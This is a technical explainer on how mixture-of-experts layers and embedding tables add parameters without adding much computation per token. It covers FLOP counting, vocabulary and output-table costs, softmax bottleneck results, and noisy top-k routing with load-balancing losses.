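# Adding parameters without adding computation: mixture-of-experts layers and large embedding tables

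## Parameters, computation and the link between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit the training data. In most networks, every parameter is used for every input, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much arithmetic per input. Two kinds of component are exceptions. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given input. An embedding table stores a long list of learned vectors, and the network reads only those that correspond to the input. Either component lets a designer add parameters while keeping the arithmetic per input nearly constant. Mixture-of-experts layers are now common, and *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng,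 Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for frontier models.

Much of the research on both components concerns language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 4, and can be read as the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the same uncertainty. Lower is better for both. Both measures depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) caution in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*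 that the constants in their fits do too.

### One multiply-add per parameter

Inside a network each token is a vector, a list of perhaps 512 or several thousand numbers. Most layers transform this vector by multiplying it with a matrix of parameters. To get output number j, the computer multiplies each input number xᵢ by the parameter Wᵢⱼ and adds up the products:

yⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ

Each parameter in a matrix is used in exactly one multiplication per token, so a matrix with p × q parameters requires p × q multiply-adds per token. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition. Many papers count it as two floating-point operations (FLOPs), so published figures for the same work can differ by a factor of two. A network is dense if it uses all its matrices on every token. Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation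 in Deep Learning*, put the ratio of parameters to computation in such networks at essentially one.

A feed-forward block is two such matrices in a row. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) uses one that takes 512 numbers, expands them to 1,024, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. It has 512 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 = 1,048,576 parameters and performs the same number of multiply-adds per token.

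A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, one of the two larger building blocks that language models have relied on, also does about one multiply-add per parameter for each token. The layer reads tokens in order and carries a memory vector from one to the next. At each step it multiplies the new input and its own previous output by four pairs of matrices. One pair produces new content, and the other three produce gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the memory to output. At a width of 512, the matrices hold 4 × (512 + 512) × 512, or about 2.1 million, parameters, which agrees with the 2 million multiply-adds per token that Shazeer and colleagues count for such a layer.

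The attention part of a transformer layer compares each token's vector with those of the earlier tokens and mixes in information from the ones that match, instead of keeping a running memory. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In the standard shape, a layer of width d has 4d² parameters in the attention matrices and 8d² in the feed-forward block.

Attention also departs slightly from the one-to-one rule, because comparing tokens with one another takes arithmetic but no parameters. For a model with 48 layers of width 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues give 1.47 billion multiply-adds per token for the matrices. The comparisons add 79 million, or about 5%. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice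 as much as the forward pass.

### Lookups and choices among experts

A table of 1 million rows with 512 numbers in each has 512 million parameters. When a token selects row 7,301, the computer copies the 512 numbers in that row without reading the other 999,999 rows. This is equivalent to multiplying the table by an input vector that has a 1 in position 7,301 and zeros everywhere else. Computing that product in full would take 512 million multiply-adds, nearly all of them multiplications by zero. The lookup can skip them only because the input is an index. The table at a language model's output has to produce a score for every vocabulary entry, so it needs the full matrix product.

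A layer can choose among experts for any input vector, not just for an index, but it needs a way to make the choice. For example, a layer might contain 256 experts, each a feed-forward block like those described above, and run 4 of them on each token. A small trained network, the router, multiplies the token's vector by a 512 × 256 matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer runs the four experts with the highest scores. The router performs 131,072 multiply-adds per token and the four experts about 4.2 million. In total, the layer stores 268.6 million parameters and performs about 4.3 million multiply-adds per token. Doubling the number of experts to 512 would double the storage but add only another 131,072 multiply-adds per token, or 3%.

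A model's total parameters are all those it stores, its active parameters are those it uses to process one token, and its inactive parameters are the difference. Cheng and colleagues count as inactive both the experts that the router did not select and the table rows that the model did not read. The smaller of the two model sizes in their comparison of experts with tables has about 5.7 billion total parameters, of which 568 million are active and about 5.1 billion are inactive.

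Their totals omit the vocabulary embedding and the output table. Conventions differ on whether to count these, and the difference can be large enough to change a comparison. The best earlier model that Shazeer and colleagues compare with theirs has 151 million parameters without the two tables and 1.8 billion with them. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the vocabulary matrices make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters, depending on model size. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts because models of different depths followed different curves of loss against size when embeddings were included, but nearly all fell on one curve when they were excluded.

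Papers measure sparsity, the share of a model that stays idle on a token, in different ways. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (E − K)/E, where E is the number of experts and K is the number that run. Running 4 of 256 experts gives a sparsity of 98.4%. The share of idle parameters in the whole model is lower, because the attention or LSTM layers around the experts always run. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the loss formula from Abnar and colleagues with a different definition of sparsity, so a sparsity value from one paper does not carry over directly to the other's results.

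### Arithmetic, storage and data movement

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists three hardware limits: how fast a chip can calculate, how fast it can move data, and how much memory it has. People who call extra parameters "cheap" are usually referring to the first limit, because the parameters add little arithmetic. The table below covers all three for the examples above, with each parameter stored as a 16-bit number (2 bytes).

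| Component | Parameters stored | Multiply-adds per token | Storage | Data read for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 512-1024-512 block | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 2.1 MB | 2.1 MB |
| 256 such blocks, 4 run per token | 268.6 million | 4.3 million | 537 MB | 8.7 MB |
| Table of 1 million rows, width 512 | 512 million | none | 1,024 MB | 0.001 MB |

Storage grows with total parameters in every row, regardless of the amount of arithmetic. Reading the parameters from memory can also take much longer than computing with them. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory, so it can perform nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A matrix of 16-bit parameters applied to a single token needs only one operation per byte. For the single feed-forward block, reading the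 parameters takes about 0.6 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.002, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle for almost all of that time.

The usual remedy is to process many tokens together, so that each parameter is read once and used several hundred times. On the H100, a dense matrix needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. Each expert gets a smaller batch, because it processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. If 300 tokens each go to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives fewer than 5 on average, and giving each expert 300 would take a batch of about 19,200. A table lookup performs no arithmetic on the numbers it fetches, so its speed depends entirely on data movement. Each token needs very little data, but when the table is on a different machine, the vectors have to cross a network, which Shazeer and colleagues identify as the handicap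 of embedding layers.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers call the general approach conditional computation. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, gives the example that if there is reason to expect a car in a picture, a network needs to run only the units that detect vehicles. Older methods such as decision trees already used only some of their parameters for each input. With 20 yes-or-no questions, a decision tree can pick one leaf out of about a million, and N questions can select from up to 2ᴺ parameters. Trees generalise poorly to inputs far from their training examples, so Cho and Bengio wanted to combine the tree's ratio of parameters to computation with the better generalisation of deep networks.

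Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, proposed conditional computation for deep networks and noted that language models already did it in their first layer, where a sentence uses only the vectors of its own words. He described the open problem as how to do the same in the rest of the model. Later in 2013, Bengio, Léonard and Courville, in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied how to train on-off gates so that a network would not have to use every parameter for every example. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, stacked two layers of experts with the same aim, but their model still combined the outputs of all the experts and so saved no computation.

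### The claim in two forms

The case for using memory in this way rests on the view, which Shazeer and colleagues state at the start of their paper, that a network's capacity "to absorb information is limited by its number of parameters". A simple argument for this view is that a network cannot reproduce an arbitrary fact, such as a telephone number, that neither its input nor its parameters contain, however long it computes. Bengio similarly argued that human-level competence must involve far more knowledge than the models of 2013 could hold, so models would need many more parameters. Such a limit makes parameters necessary, but it does not determine how much computation a network needs to make good use of them.

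N is the total number of parameters and M is the number of multiply-adds per token. The strong form of the claim is that loss depends almost entirely on N, so changing M at a given N hardly matters. The weak form is that loss falls as N rises at constant M. The weak form can be true and the strong form false if raising M also lowers loss.

Experiments on dense models cannot answer either question, because M and N are nearly equal in these models. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of N (embeddings excluded) lowers the loss of a dense transformer by about 5%, as long as there is enough training data and training time. Each doubling of N also doubled M, so the result is equally compatible with the improvement coming entirely from parameters or entirely from computation. Abnar and colleagues make the same point about scaling studies in general, arguing that parameter count is a reasonable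 measure of capacity as long as it tracks computation, but that the two must be studied together once an architecture separates them. Experts and tables separate them by adding parameters with little computation. A looped network applies the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

The strong form fails if it is applied without restriction. Shazeer and colleagues list results on a benchmark of news sentences for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from stored statistics about runs of up to five words. It has 1.8 billion parameters, performs about ten operations per word and reaches a perplexity of 67.6. An LSTM with the same number of parameters, including vocabulary tables, performs 151 million multiply-adds per word (not counting the output table) and reaches 30.6. The two models differ in much more than their computation, so the gap does not measure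 the effect of computation alone. It does mean that the strong form is only worth testing among broadly similar networks, over a limited range of M.

The weak form is also ambiguous, because "held fixed" can mean two things. Some experiments fix the computation per token and train every model on the same text. Others, including those of Abnar and colleagues, fix the total training computation, which is roughly 6 FLOPs × active parameters × training tokens. When the total is fixed, a model with half the active parameters trains on twice as much text, so any improvement in its loss may come partly from the additional data.

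## Input and output word tables: why one is cheap and the other is not

A language model's embedding table and output table each have one row per vocabulary entry. They can have the same number of parameters but require vastly different amounts of computation. The difference is easy to see in the recurrent models that Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), because a vocabulary of 793,471 whole words put most of the parameters into the tables. They trained the models on a public benchmark of about 0.8 billion words of news.

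### Reading one row, scoring every row

The smallest of these models has a single LSTM layer with a memory of 512 numbers. A projection matrix maps the layer's output to the width of the tables, also 512. The larger models have memories of up to 8,192 numbers, but the projection keeps the width at 512, 1,024 or 2,048, so the tables do not have to grow with the memory. At width 512, each table has 793,471 × 512, or about 406 million, parameters. The two tables together have 812 million, compared with 2.4 million in the smallest model's LSTM layer.

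For each input word, the model copies one row. At the output, it multiplies its last vector h with the vector e of every word w and converts the scores into probabilities:

z(w) = h · e(w)

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v))

The second formula is the softmax, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its denominator includes every word in the vocabulary, so computing the probability of even one word requires all 793,471 scores. A lookup can't replace this work because it needs a row number, which is what the model has to predict.

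The best model with two ordinary tables has two LSTM layers and a width of 1,024. Its output table takes 812 million multiply-adds per word, 84% of the total, while the recurrent layers take 151 million. In the smallest model, the figures are 406 million and 2.4 million. The output table also requires reading much more data. With 16-bit parameters, an H100 that handles one word at a time would need about half a millisecond to read the larger output table (1.6 GB), whereas the input table only requires reading one 2 KB row. Some models use a single table for both input and output, which halves the storage but doesn't change the arithmetic at the output.

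### Sampling the output table in training

The loss for one word is −z(t) + ln Σᵥ exp(z(v)), where t is the correct next word. Only the sum takes much computation, and importance sampling estimates it from a random subset of the vocabulary. The method draws words from a fixed "noise" distribution q and divides each term exp(z(w)) by q(w), so that words drawn often are not overcounted.

Jozefowicz and colleagues derive the same method from a task in which the model picks out the correct word from a set that also contains noise words. The model does this with a softmax over the adjusted scores z(w) − ln q(w). Without the adjustment, training would push the scores of words often drawn as noise too low.

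Each of their training steps covered 2,560 target words, which all shared the same 8,192 noise words. Each target therefore needed 8,193 scores instead of 793,471, or about 8.4 million multiply-adds at width 1,024, a reduction of nearly 100-fold. A related method, noise contrastive estimation, classifies each word separately as real or noise. It learned more slowly. After five passes through the data, a model with a memory of 2,048 numbers had a perplexity of 58 with that method and 47.5 with importance sampling. After 50 passes, the difference was smaller, with perplexities of 46.1 and 43.7.

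However, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) point out in *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* that the estimate is biased unless the samples follow the model's own softmax distribution. Drawing such samples exactly would require computing every score, which the method is meant to avoid. Practical samplers can only approximate the distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that a closer match leads to faster convergence and better generalisation.

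Sampling doesn't help once the model has to produce probabilities. A word that outscores 8,192 random words may still score lower than one of the 785,000 that the sampler left out, and its probability depends on a sum over the whole vocabulary. An older alternative, the hierarchical softmax, saves computation in both training and use. It arranges the words as the leaves of a tree and calculates a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the branches leading to it, which would take about 20 yes-or-no decisions for this vocabulary. The quality of the predictions depends on finding a good tree, and Jozefowicz and colleagues did not try this method.

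Shazeer and colleagues leave the output table out of their operation counts. By their count, a model of width 1,024 needs 17 times as many multiply-adds per word as one of width 512 (151 million versus 8.9 million). If both models have to produce full probabilities, counting the output table reduces the ratio to 2.3.

### Equal totals and unequal results

The table below lists results from Jozefowicz and colleagues. The operation counts for the recurrent layers follow from the layer sizes, and those for the output assume that the model scores every word.

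| Model (memory size, table width) | Total parameters, with both tables | Recurrent multiply-adds per word | Output multiply-adds per word | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 512, 512 | 0.82 billion | 2.4 million | 406 million | 54.1 |
| 1 layer, 1,024, 512 | 0.82 billion | 4.7 million | 406 million | 48.2 |
| 1 layer, 2,048, 512 | 0.83 billion | 9.4 million | 406 million | 43.7 |
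| 1 layer, 8,192, 2,048 | 3.3 billion | 151 million | 1,625 million | 32.2 |
| 2 layers, 8,192, 1,024 | 1.8 billion | 151 million | 812 million | 30.6 |
| The same, input vectors from spelling | 1.04 billion | 151 million | 812 million | 30.0 |
| The same, input and output vectors from spelling | 0.29 billion | 151 million | 812 million | 39.8 |
| The same, plus a correction for each word | 0.39 billion | 151 million | 812 million | 35.8 |

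The first three models have almost the same total parameter count, but perplexity falls from 54.1 to 43.7, a difference of 0.21 nats in loss. Only the LSTM layer grew, by 7 million parameters, which is less than 1% of the total. Total parameter count alone therefore does not predict quality when it includes the tables. As in other dense models, parameters and computation grew together, so their effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

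The model with 3.3 billion parameters is slightly worse than the one with 1.8 billion, although their recurrent layers do the same amount of arithmetic. The two models also differ in depth and strength of regularisation, so this does not show that wide tables do harm. Jozefowicz and colleagues report that extra width helped but added many parameters relative to the gain. Two models from before 2016 that relied on huge collections of n-gram features are more extreme examples. They had 20 and 33 billion parameters and reached perplexities of 51.3 and 52.9, worse than the LSTM with 4.7 million parameters outside its tables.

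The input table helps little for its size, partly because most of its rows belong to rare words. Training changes an input row only when its word appears in the text, and many of the 793,471 words rarely appear. When Jozefowicz and colleagues restricted the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words, the gap between training and test results shrank, which they took as a sign that rare words had received too much capacity.

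### Computing the vectors from spelling

Jozefowicz and colleagues also replaced the input table with a network that computes each word's vector from its characters. The network slides 4,096 learned filters along the spelling, keeps each filter's strongest response, and maps the results to a vector of the usual width. It has 72 million parameters, compared with about 820 million for the table. Perplexity improved slightly, from 30.6 to 30.0, so the model did not need a separately learned vector for each input word. Training became a little slower because the network has to compute each vector instead of looking it up. After training, all the vectors can be computed once and saved in a table, which then replaces the network.

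Doing the same at the output worked much less well. With vectors from spelling on both sides, the model had only 293 million parameters, but its perplexity rose to 39.8. The researchers attribute this to the character network giving similar vectors to words with similar spellings, even when their meanings are unrelated. This matters more at the output, where the model has to tell each word apart from all the others.

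Adding a learned correction of 128 numbers per word, about 100 million parameters in all, lowered perplexity to 35.8, recovering roughly 40% of what the model had lost. Giving each word its own parameters therefore helped far more at the output than at the input, at least in this setup. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the character network, though, because the researchers froze the LSTM layers of a finished model and trained only the new output part, so the recurrent layers could not adapt.

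Spelling-based vectors save storage but no arithmetic when the model runs, since it still has to compare h with 793,471 vectors. To avoid these comparisons, Jozefowicz and colleagues tried a small LSTM that spells out the next word one character at a time. The amount of computation it needs does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, but its perplexity was 47.9, worse than that of the 2,048-512 model, which has 9.4 million recurrent parameters.

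### How large a vocabulary should be

Later models split rare words into pieces, and vocabularies now typically have between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Within that range, a larger vocabulary has an advantage to weigh against its cost: each token covers more text, so the model needs fewer steps to process a page. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), by Chaofan Tao and colleagues, writes the training computation in FLOPs as

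C ≈ 6 × (B + V × d) × H × f(V)

where B is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, V the vocabulary size, d the width, H the number of characters in the training text and f(V) the number of tokens per character. The formula counts V × d once, not twice, because the input table adds almost no arithmetic. A larger V makes the bracket larger and f(V) smaller. With the paper's fitted curve for f, going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens shortens a text by about 24%. Going from 32,000 to 256,000 shortens it by only another 10%, for the same eightfold growth of the table.

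To find the best V, Tao and colleagues trained models with B between 33 million and 1.13 billion and V between 4,000 and 96,000, and compared them at equal training computation. Ordinary loss rises when there are more tokens to choose from, so they used a corrected loss that measures how much the context improves the prediction compared with using only each token's overall frequency. The best size of the vocabulary table grew in proportion to B^0.83, so when B is ten times larger, the best table is about 6.8 times larger.

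Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Under the formula, it should have at least 216,000, although this extrapolates far beyond the models used in the fit. In a direct test with about 3 billion parameters, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to the 43,000 given by the formula raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 50.3% to 51.6% for the same computation.

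*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds instead that the best amount of text per token does not increase with model size. The paper attributes much of its disagreement with Tao and colleagues to the output table. Tao and colleagues changed the text per token by changing the vocabulary, which also changed the size of the tables. At small compute budgets this favours small vocabularies, because the computation saved can go into longer training. In a large model the output table accounts for a negligible share of the computation, so this advantage disappears. If this explanation is right, part of the growth that Tao and colleagues measured comes from the output table's shrinking share of the computation, and that part should level off in large models.

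Neither result necessarily holds for models with experts. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026), whose runs reach 2.3 billion parameters, notes that these models divide computation differently between the body and the output table and may have a different best vocabulary size. A model with few active parameters uses a larger share of its computation on the output table than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

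### Reducing the cost in current models

The output table takes up the largest share of parameters and computation in small models. *FlashHead* (2026) reports that it accounts for up to 60% of the parameters and 50% of the computation in models for consumer devices. Its method groups the tokens into clusters in advance, scores the clusters, and then searches only the promising ones. This resembles a router selecting experts and requires no retraining. The search can miss a token that the full computation would have found, so the method works well only if the clusters match the model's actual predictions.

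In training, memory can be a bigger problem than arithmetic. A standard implementation stores a score for each vocabulary entry at each training position. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, calculated that these scores take up 40% of training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000, and 89% for Gemma 2 2B, which has 256,000. For Gemma, the scores for one 80,000-token sequence would fill the memory of an 80 GB chip.

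"Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models" avoids storing all the output scores at once. The loss depends only on the correct token's score and one sum over the vocabulary, so the method computes the scores in small blocks in the chip's fast internal memory, adds each block to a running total and discards it. The backward pass computes the scores again and skips entries too small to affect the result. For Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the memory for the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training. The forward pass still scores every token, so it needs as many multiply-adds as before.

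### What a narrow last layer can express

The output table has another limitation that adding layers or experts before it cannot remove. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes this limitation using a matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row for each possible context and one column for each token. The model has to reproduce this matrix as a product of context vectors and token vectors, each with d numbers. Such a product has rank at most d, so every row is a combination of at most d basic rows.

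With d = 1, for example, the model represents each context as a single number, so all contexts must rank the tokens in the same order or its reverse. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes the rank by at most one. So if d is smaller than the true rank minus one, the model gets the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however powerful its other layers are.

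This matters only if real language has a high rank, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues argue that it does and offer indirect evidence. Their alternative, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several context vectors, applies a softmax to each and averages the resulting probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the scores, so d no longer limits the rank.

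On a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary model's predictions had a rank of 400, equal to its width, while those of a mixture of 15 softmaxes had a rank of 9,981. Test perplexity fell from 58.6 with 3 softmaxes to 56.0 with 15. Using 20 did not increase the rank or improve perplexity further. Averaging the context vectors before a single softmax, which retains the rank limit, gave a perplexity of 57.6 with the same number of parameters as the mixture of 15.

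Yang and colleagues also tested the mixture of softmaxes on the billion-word benchmark, with the vocabulary reduced to 100,000 words. The mixture reached a perplexity of 37.1 with 113 million parameters, while the ordinary model reached 42.8 with 119 million. The better model had slightly fewer parameters and did more computation, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim about parameters. In most settings, mixtures of up to 15 softmaxes made training two to three times slower.

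The limit is also weaker than it sounds. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if all the token vectors lie on a circle, a context vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest score, and making the context vector longer raises the token's probability. A narrow layer can therefore get the top prediction right in every context, but it cannot match all the other probabilities at the same time.

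### Gradients through the output table

Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs in training. The error signal at the output has one number per vocabulary entry, and the output table compresses it to d numbers before it reaches the rest of the model. In five families of published models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they found that the part of the signal removed by this compression has 95% to 99% of the signal's length. The surviving part is at right angles to the removed part, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has about 14% to 31% of the original length. A mixture of softmaxes does not avoid this compression, because its error signal also passes through a last vector of d numbers.

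To measure the effect, they trained eight models with the same transformer layers and about 2 billion parameters each. They split the output table into two matrices with a shared dimension, which they varied from 32 to 4,096. The widest version needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference. But a narrow shared dimension restricts both the predictions and the error signal, so the experiment does not establish which restriction slowed training.

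Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in much smaller models. One version kept the full output table and restricted only the signal sent back to the earlier layers. Another used a low-rank table for both the predictions and the backward signal. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.06 nats, and halving the rank of the whole table raised it by 0.18 nats.

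Murugan also found that the part of the signal that does not reach the earlier layers is still useful, because it trains the output table. In a smaller model, removing it from the table's updates raised the loss by 0.63. These results suggest that most of the slowdown in the larger experiment came from the restricted predictions. However, the models differ almost a thousandfold in size, and the causes may contribute in different proportions at 2 billion parameters.

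Attempts to recover the lost signal have had little success. All three modifications that Godey and Artzi tried slowed convergence, and none of Murugan's additional feedback routes reliably beat ordinary training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) instead adds a second prediction path beside the output table, so that part of both the prediction and the error signal bypasses the narrow layer.

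## How a mixture-of-experts layer works between recurrent layers

Shazeer and colleagues kept the input and output tables of earlier language models and added their new parameters in the middle of the network. Their basic model has an embedding table, an LSTM layer, a mixture-of-experts layer, another LSTM layer and an output table. The vectors passed between these layers each have 512 numbers.

### One token's path

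Suppose the model has reached the word "a" in "the city plays a central role". It looks up the embedding vector for "a", and the lower LSTM combines this vector with its memory of the preceding words. The model then adds the embedding vector to the LSTM's output. This shortcut, called a residual connection, helps gradients reach the earlier layers. The sum, x, is the input to the mixture-of-experts layer.

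The router gives every expert a score for x and picks four. Each expert is a 512-1024-512 feed-forward block with its own parameters. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight, called a gate value, and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is its gate value. The sum covers all n experts, but only four have nonzero gate values, so the layer doesn't compute the others.

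A sigmoid function then maps each number in y to a value between 0 and 1. The model adds x to the result through another residual connection and passes the sum to the upper LSTM, whose output goes to the output table.

Since x also reflects the preceding words, the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. Shazeer and colleagues took an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts per layer and, for a few experts, listed the inputs with the highest gate values. One expert's list consisted of "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "assume a leadership". Another's contained words for speed, such as "rapid" and "swift".

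Such lists cover only each expert's strongest inputs, so they don't show how much the choice of expert matters. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) tests this more directly in an image model by replacing one trained router at a time with a random one. Random choices did little harm in most of the middle layers but a lot of harm in the last two expert layers.

### Choosing two experts out of four

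The simplest router would multiply x by a 512 × n matrix W_g and apply a softmax, which gives every expert a positive gate value. Shazeer and colleagues use noisy top-k gating instead. It adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest and applies the softmax to those alone:

H(x)ᵢ = (x · W_g)ᵢ + εᵢ × softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ)

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

For each expert, εᵢ is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second trained matrix, W_noise, determines how much noise each score gets, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) keeps that amount positive. KeepTopK replaces every score outside the top k with −∞, which the softmax turns into a gate value of zero.

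The table below works through a made-up example with four experts, k = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

| Expert | Score before noise | Noise | Score after noise | Gate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Expert 1's gate value is e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^1.0) = 0.71, and expert 3's is 0.29. Without noise, the router would have picked experts 1 and 2. If vectors had only two numbers and the experts' outputs were E₁(x) = (2, −1) and E₃(x) = (0, 3), the layer's output would be 0.71 × (2, −1) + 0.29 × (0, 3) = (1.42, 0.16).

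In practice the computer processes many tokens at once. Rau's *moe.py*, a PyTorch version of the layer, splits this work into two steps. The dispatch step collects the vectors of all the tokens routed to each expert, so that the expert can process them together. The combine step multiplies the experts' outputs by the gate values and adds up the results for each token. The program adds noise only during training.

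### How gradients reach the router

The selection itself provides no gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same experts selected. But the gate values of the selected experts vary smoothly with their scores. They also multiply the experts' outputs, so they affect the loss, and ordinary backpropagation can reach the router through them. If the router has selected experts i and j, then

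∂y/∂H(x)ᵢ = G(x)ᵢ × G(x)ⱼ × (Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x))

In the example, the derivative of y with respect to expert 3's score is 0.29 × 0.71 × ((0, 3) − (2, −1)), or about (−0.41, 0.82). Raising this score lowers the first number in y and raises the second. If that change would reduce the loss, training raises expert 3's score and lowers expert 1's. The router's update depends on the difference between the outputs of the two experts that ran.

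Experts 2 and 4 did not run, so the prediction loss for this token does not change their parameters or their scores. The gradient contains no information about whether expert 2 would have given a better output. The noise reduces this problem somewhat, because other draws will select an expert that narrowly missed. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes a later method, DenseMixer, that computes a router gradient from all the experts' outputs during training.

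With k = 1, the softmax has only one score, so the gate value is always 1 and its derivative is zero. According to *Switch Transformers* (2021), Shazeer and colleagues had earlier conjectured that a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn. *Switch Transformers* got k = 1 to work by applying the softmax to all the scores before selecting an expert, so the gate value still varies.

Top-k selection also makes the output jump when two scores cross. If expert 2's noisy score rose past expert 3's, the layer would abruptly replace expert 3's output with expert 2's. Shazeer and colleagues called these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but had not found them to be a problem in practice.

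### Collapse onto a few experts

When Shazeer and colleagues trained the router on the prediction loss alone, it tended to give large gate values to the same few experts for every input. An expert that does well early gets more tokens, so it trains faster and its advantage grows. The rarely used experts still take up memory but contribute almost nothing.

Eigen and colleagues had seen the same feedback in 2013 and prevented it with a hard limit. They kept a running total of each expert's gate values. When an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a set margin, they set its gate value to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Once the experts had developed under this limit, the researchers removed it and continued training.

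*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) analyses the feedback in a simplified model, in which pᵢ is the share of the routing weight that goes to expert i and ℓᵢ is that expert's loss. The model assumes that shares shift towards the experts with lower loss, so that

d ln(pᵢ/pⱼ)/dt = ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ

An expert's share grows relative to another's whenever its loss is lower, and a larger share makes it improve faster. With two experts, even an arbitrarily small initial lead ends with one of them holding the entire share.

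*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) presents another two-expert model, in which a softmax and positive feedback are enough to cause an abrupt shift to an uneven load. The shift shows hysteresis, meaning that reducing the feedback to the level at which the imbalance appeared does not restore the balance. Both models leave out much of real training, including selecting only the top k experts, so they explain how a collapse can happen but don't predict when it will happen in a particular network.

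### Two balancing losses

Shazeer and colleagues add two terms to the training loss that penalise imbalance without forbidding it. The importance of an expert is the sum of its gate values over a batch. The importance loss is

L_importance = w_importance × CV(Importance)²

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is zero when all experts have equal importance. The researchers set the weight w_importance by hand to control how much the term counts.

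Experts with equal importance can still process different numbers of tokens. Suppose the gating network sends each of 90 tokens to two of three experts. Half go to A with a gate value of 2/3 and to C with 1/3, and the other half go to B with 2/3 and to C with 1/3. All three experts have an importance of 30, but C processes 90 tokens while A and B process 45 each. The device that holds C therefore needs more memory and takes longer than the others.

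A second term therefore balances the load, the number of tokens that each expert receives. This number is a whole number that changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The layer replaces it with the probability that the router would select expert i if it drew new noise for that expert and left the other scores as they were:

P(x, i) = Φ( ((x · W_g)ᵢ − tᵢ) / softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and tᵢ is the kth-highest noisy score among the other experts. In the four-expert example, expert 2 has a score of 1.0 before noise and must exceed expert 3's noisy score of 1.0, so its probability of being selected is 0.5. The probabilities for experts 1, 3 and 4 are about 0.995, 0.58 and 0.001. Adding up each expert's probabilities over the batch gives its estimated load, and the load loss is w_load × CV(Load)².

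Because expert 2's probability varies smoothly with its score, the load loss can raise or lower that score even though the expert did not run. This adjustment is only for balancing the load and does not depend on whether expert 2 would have helped with the prediction.

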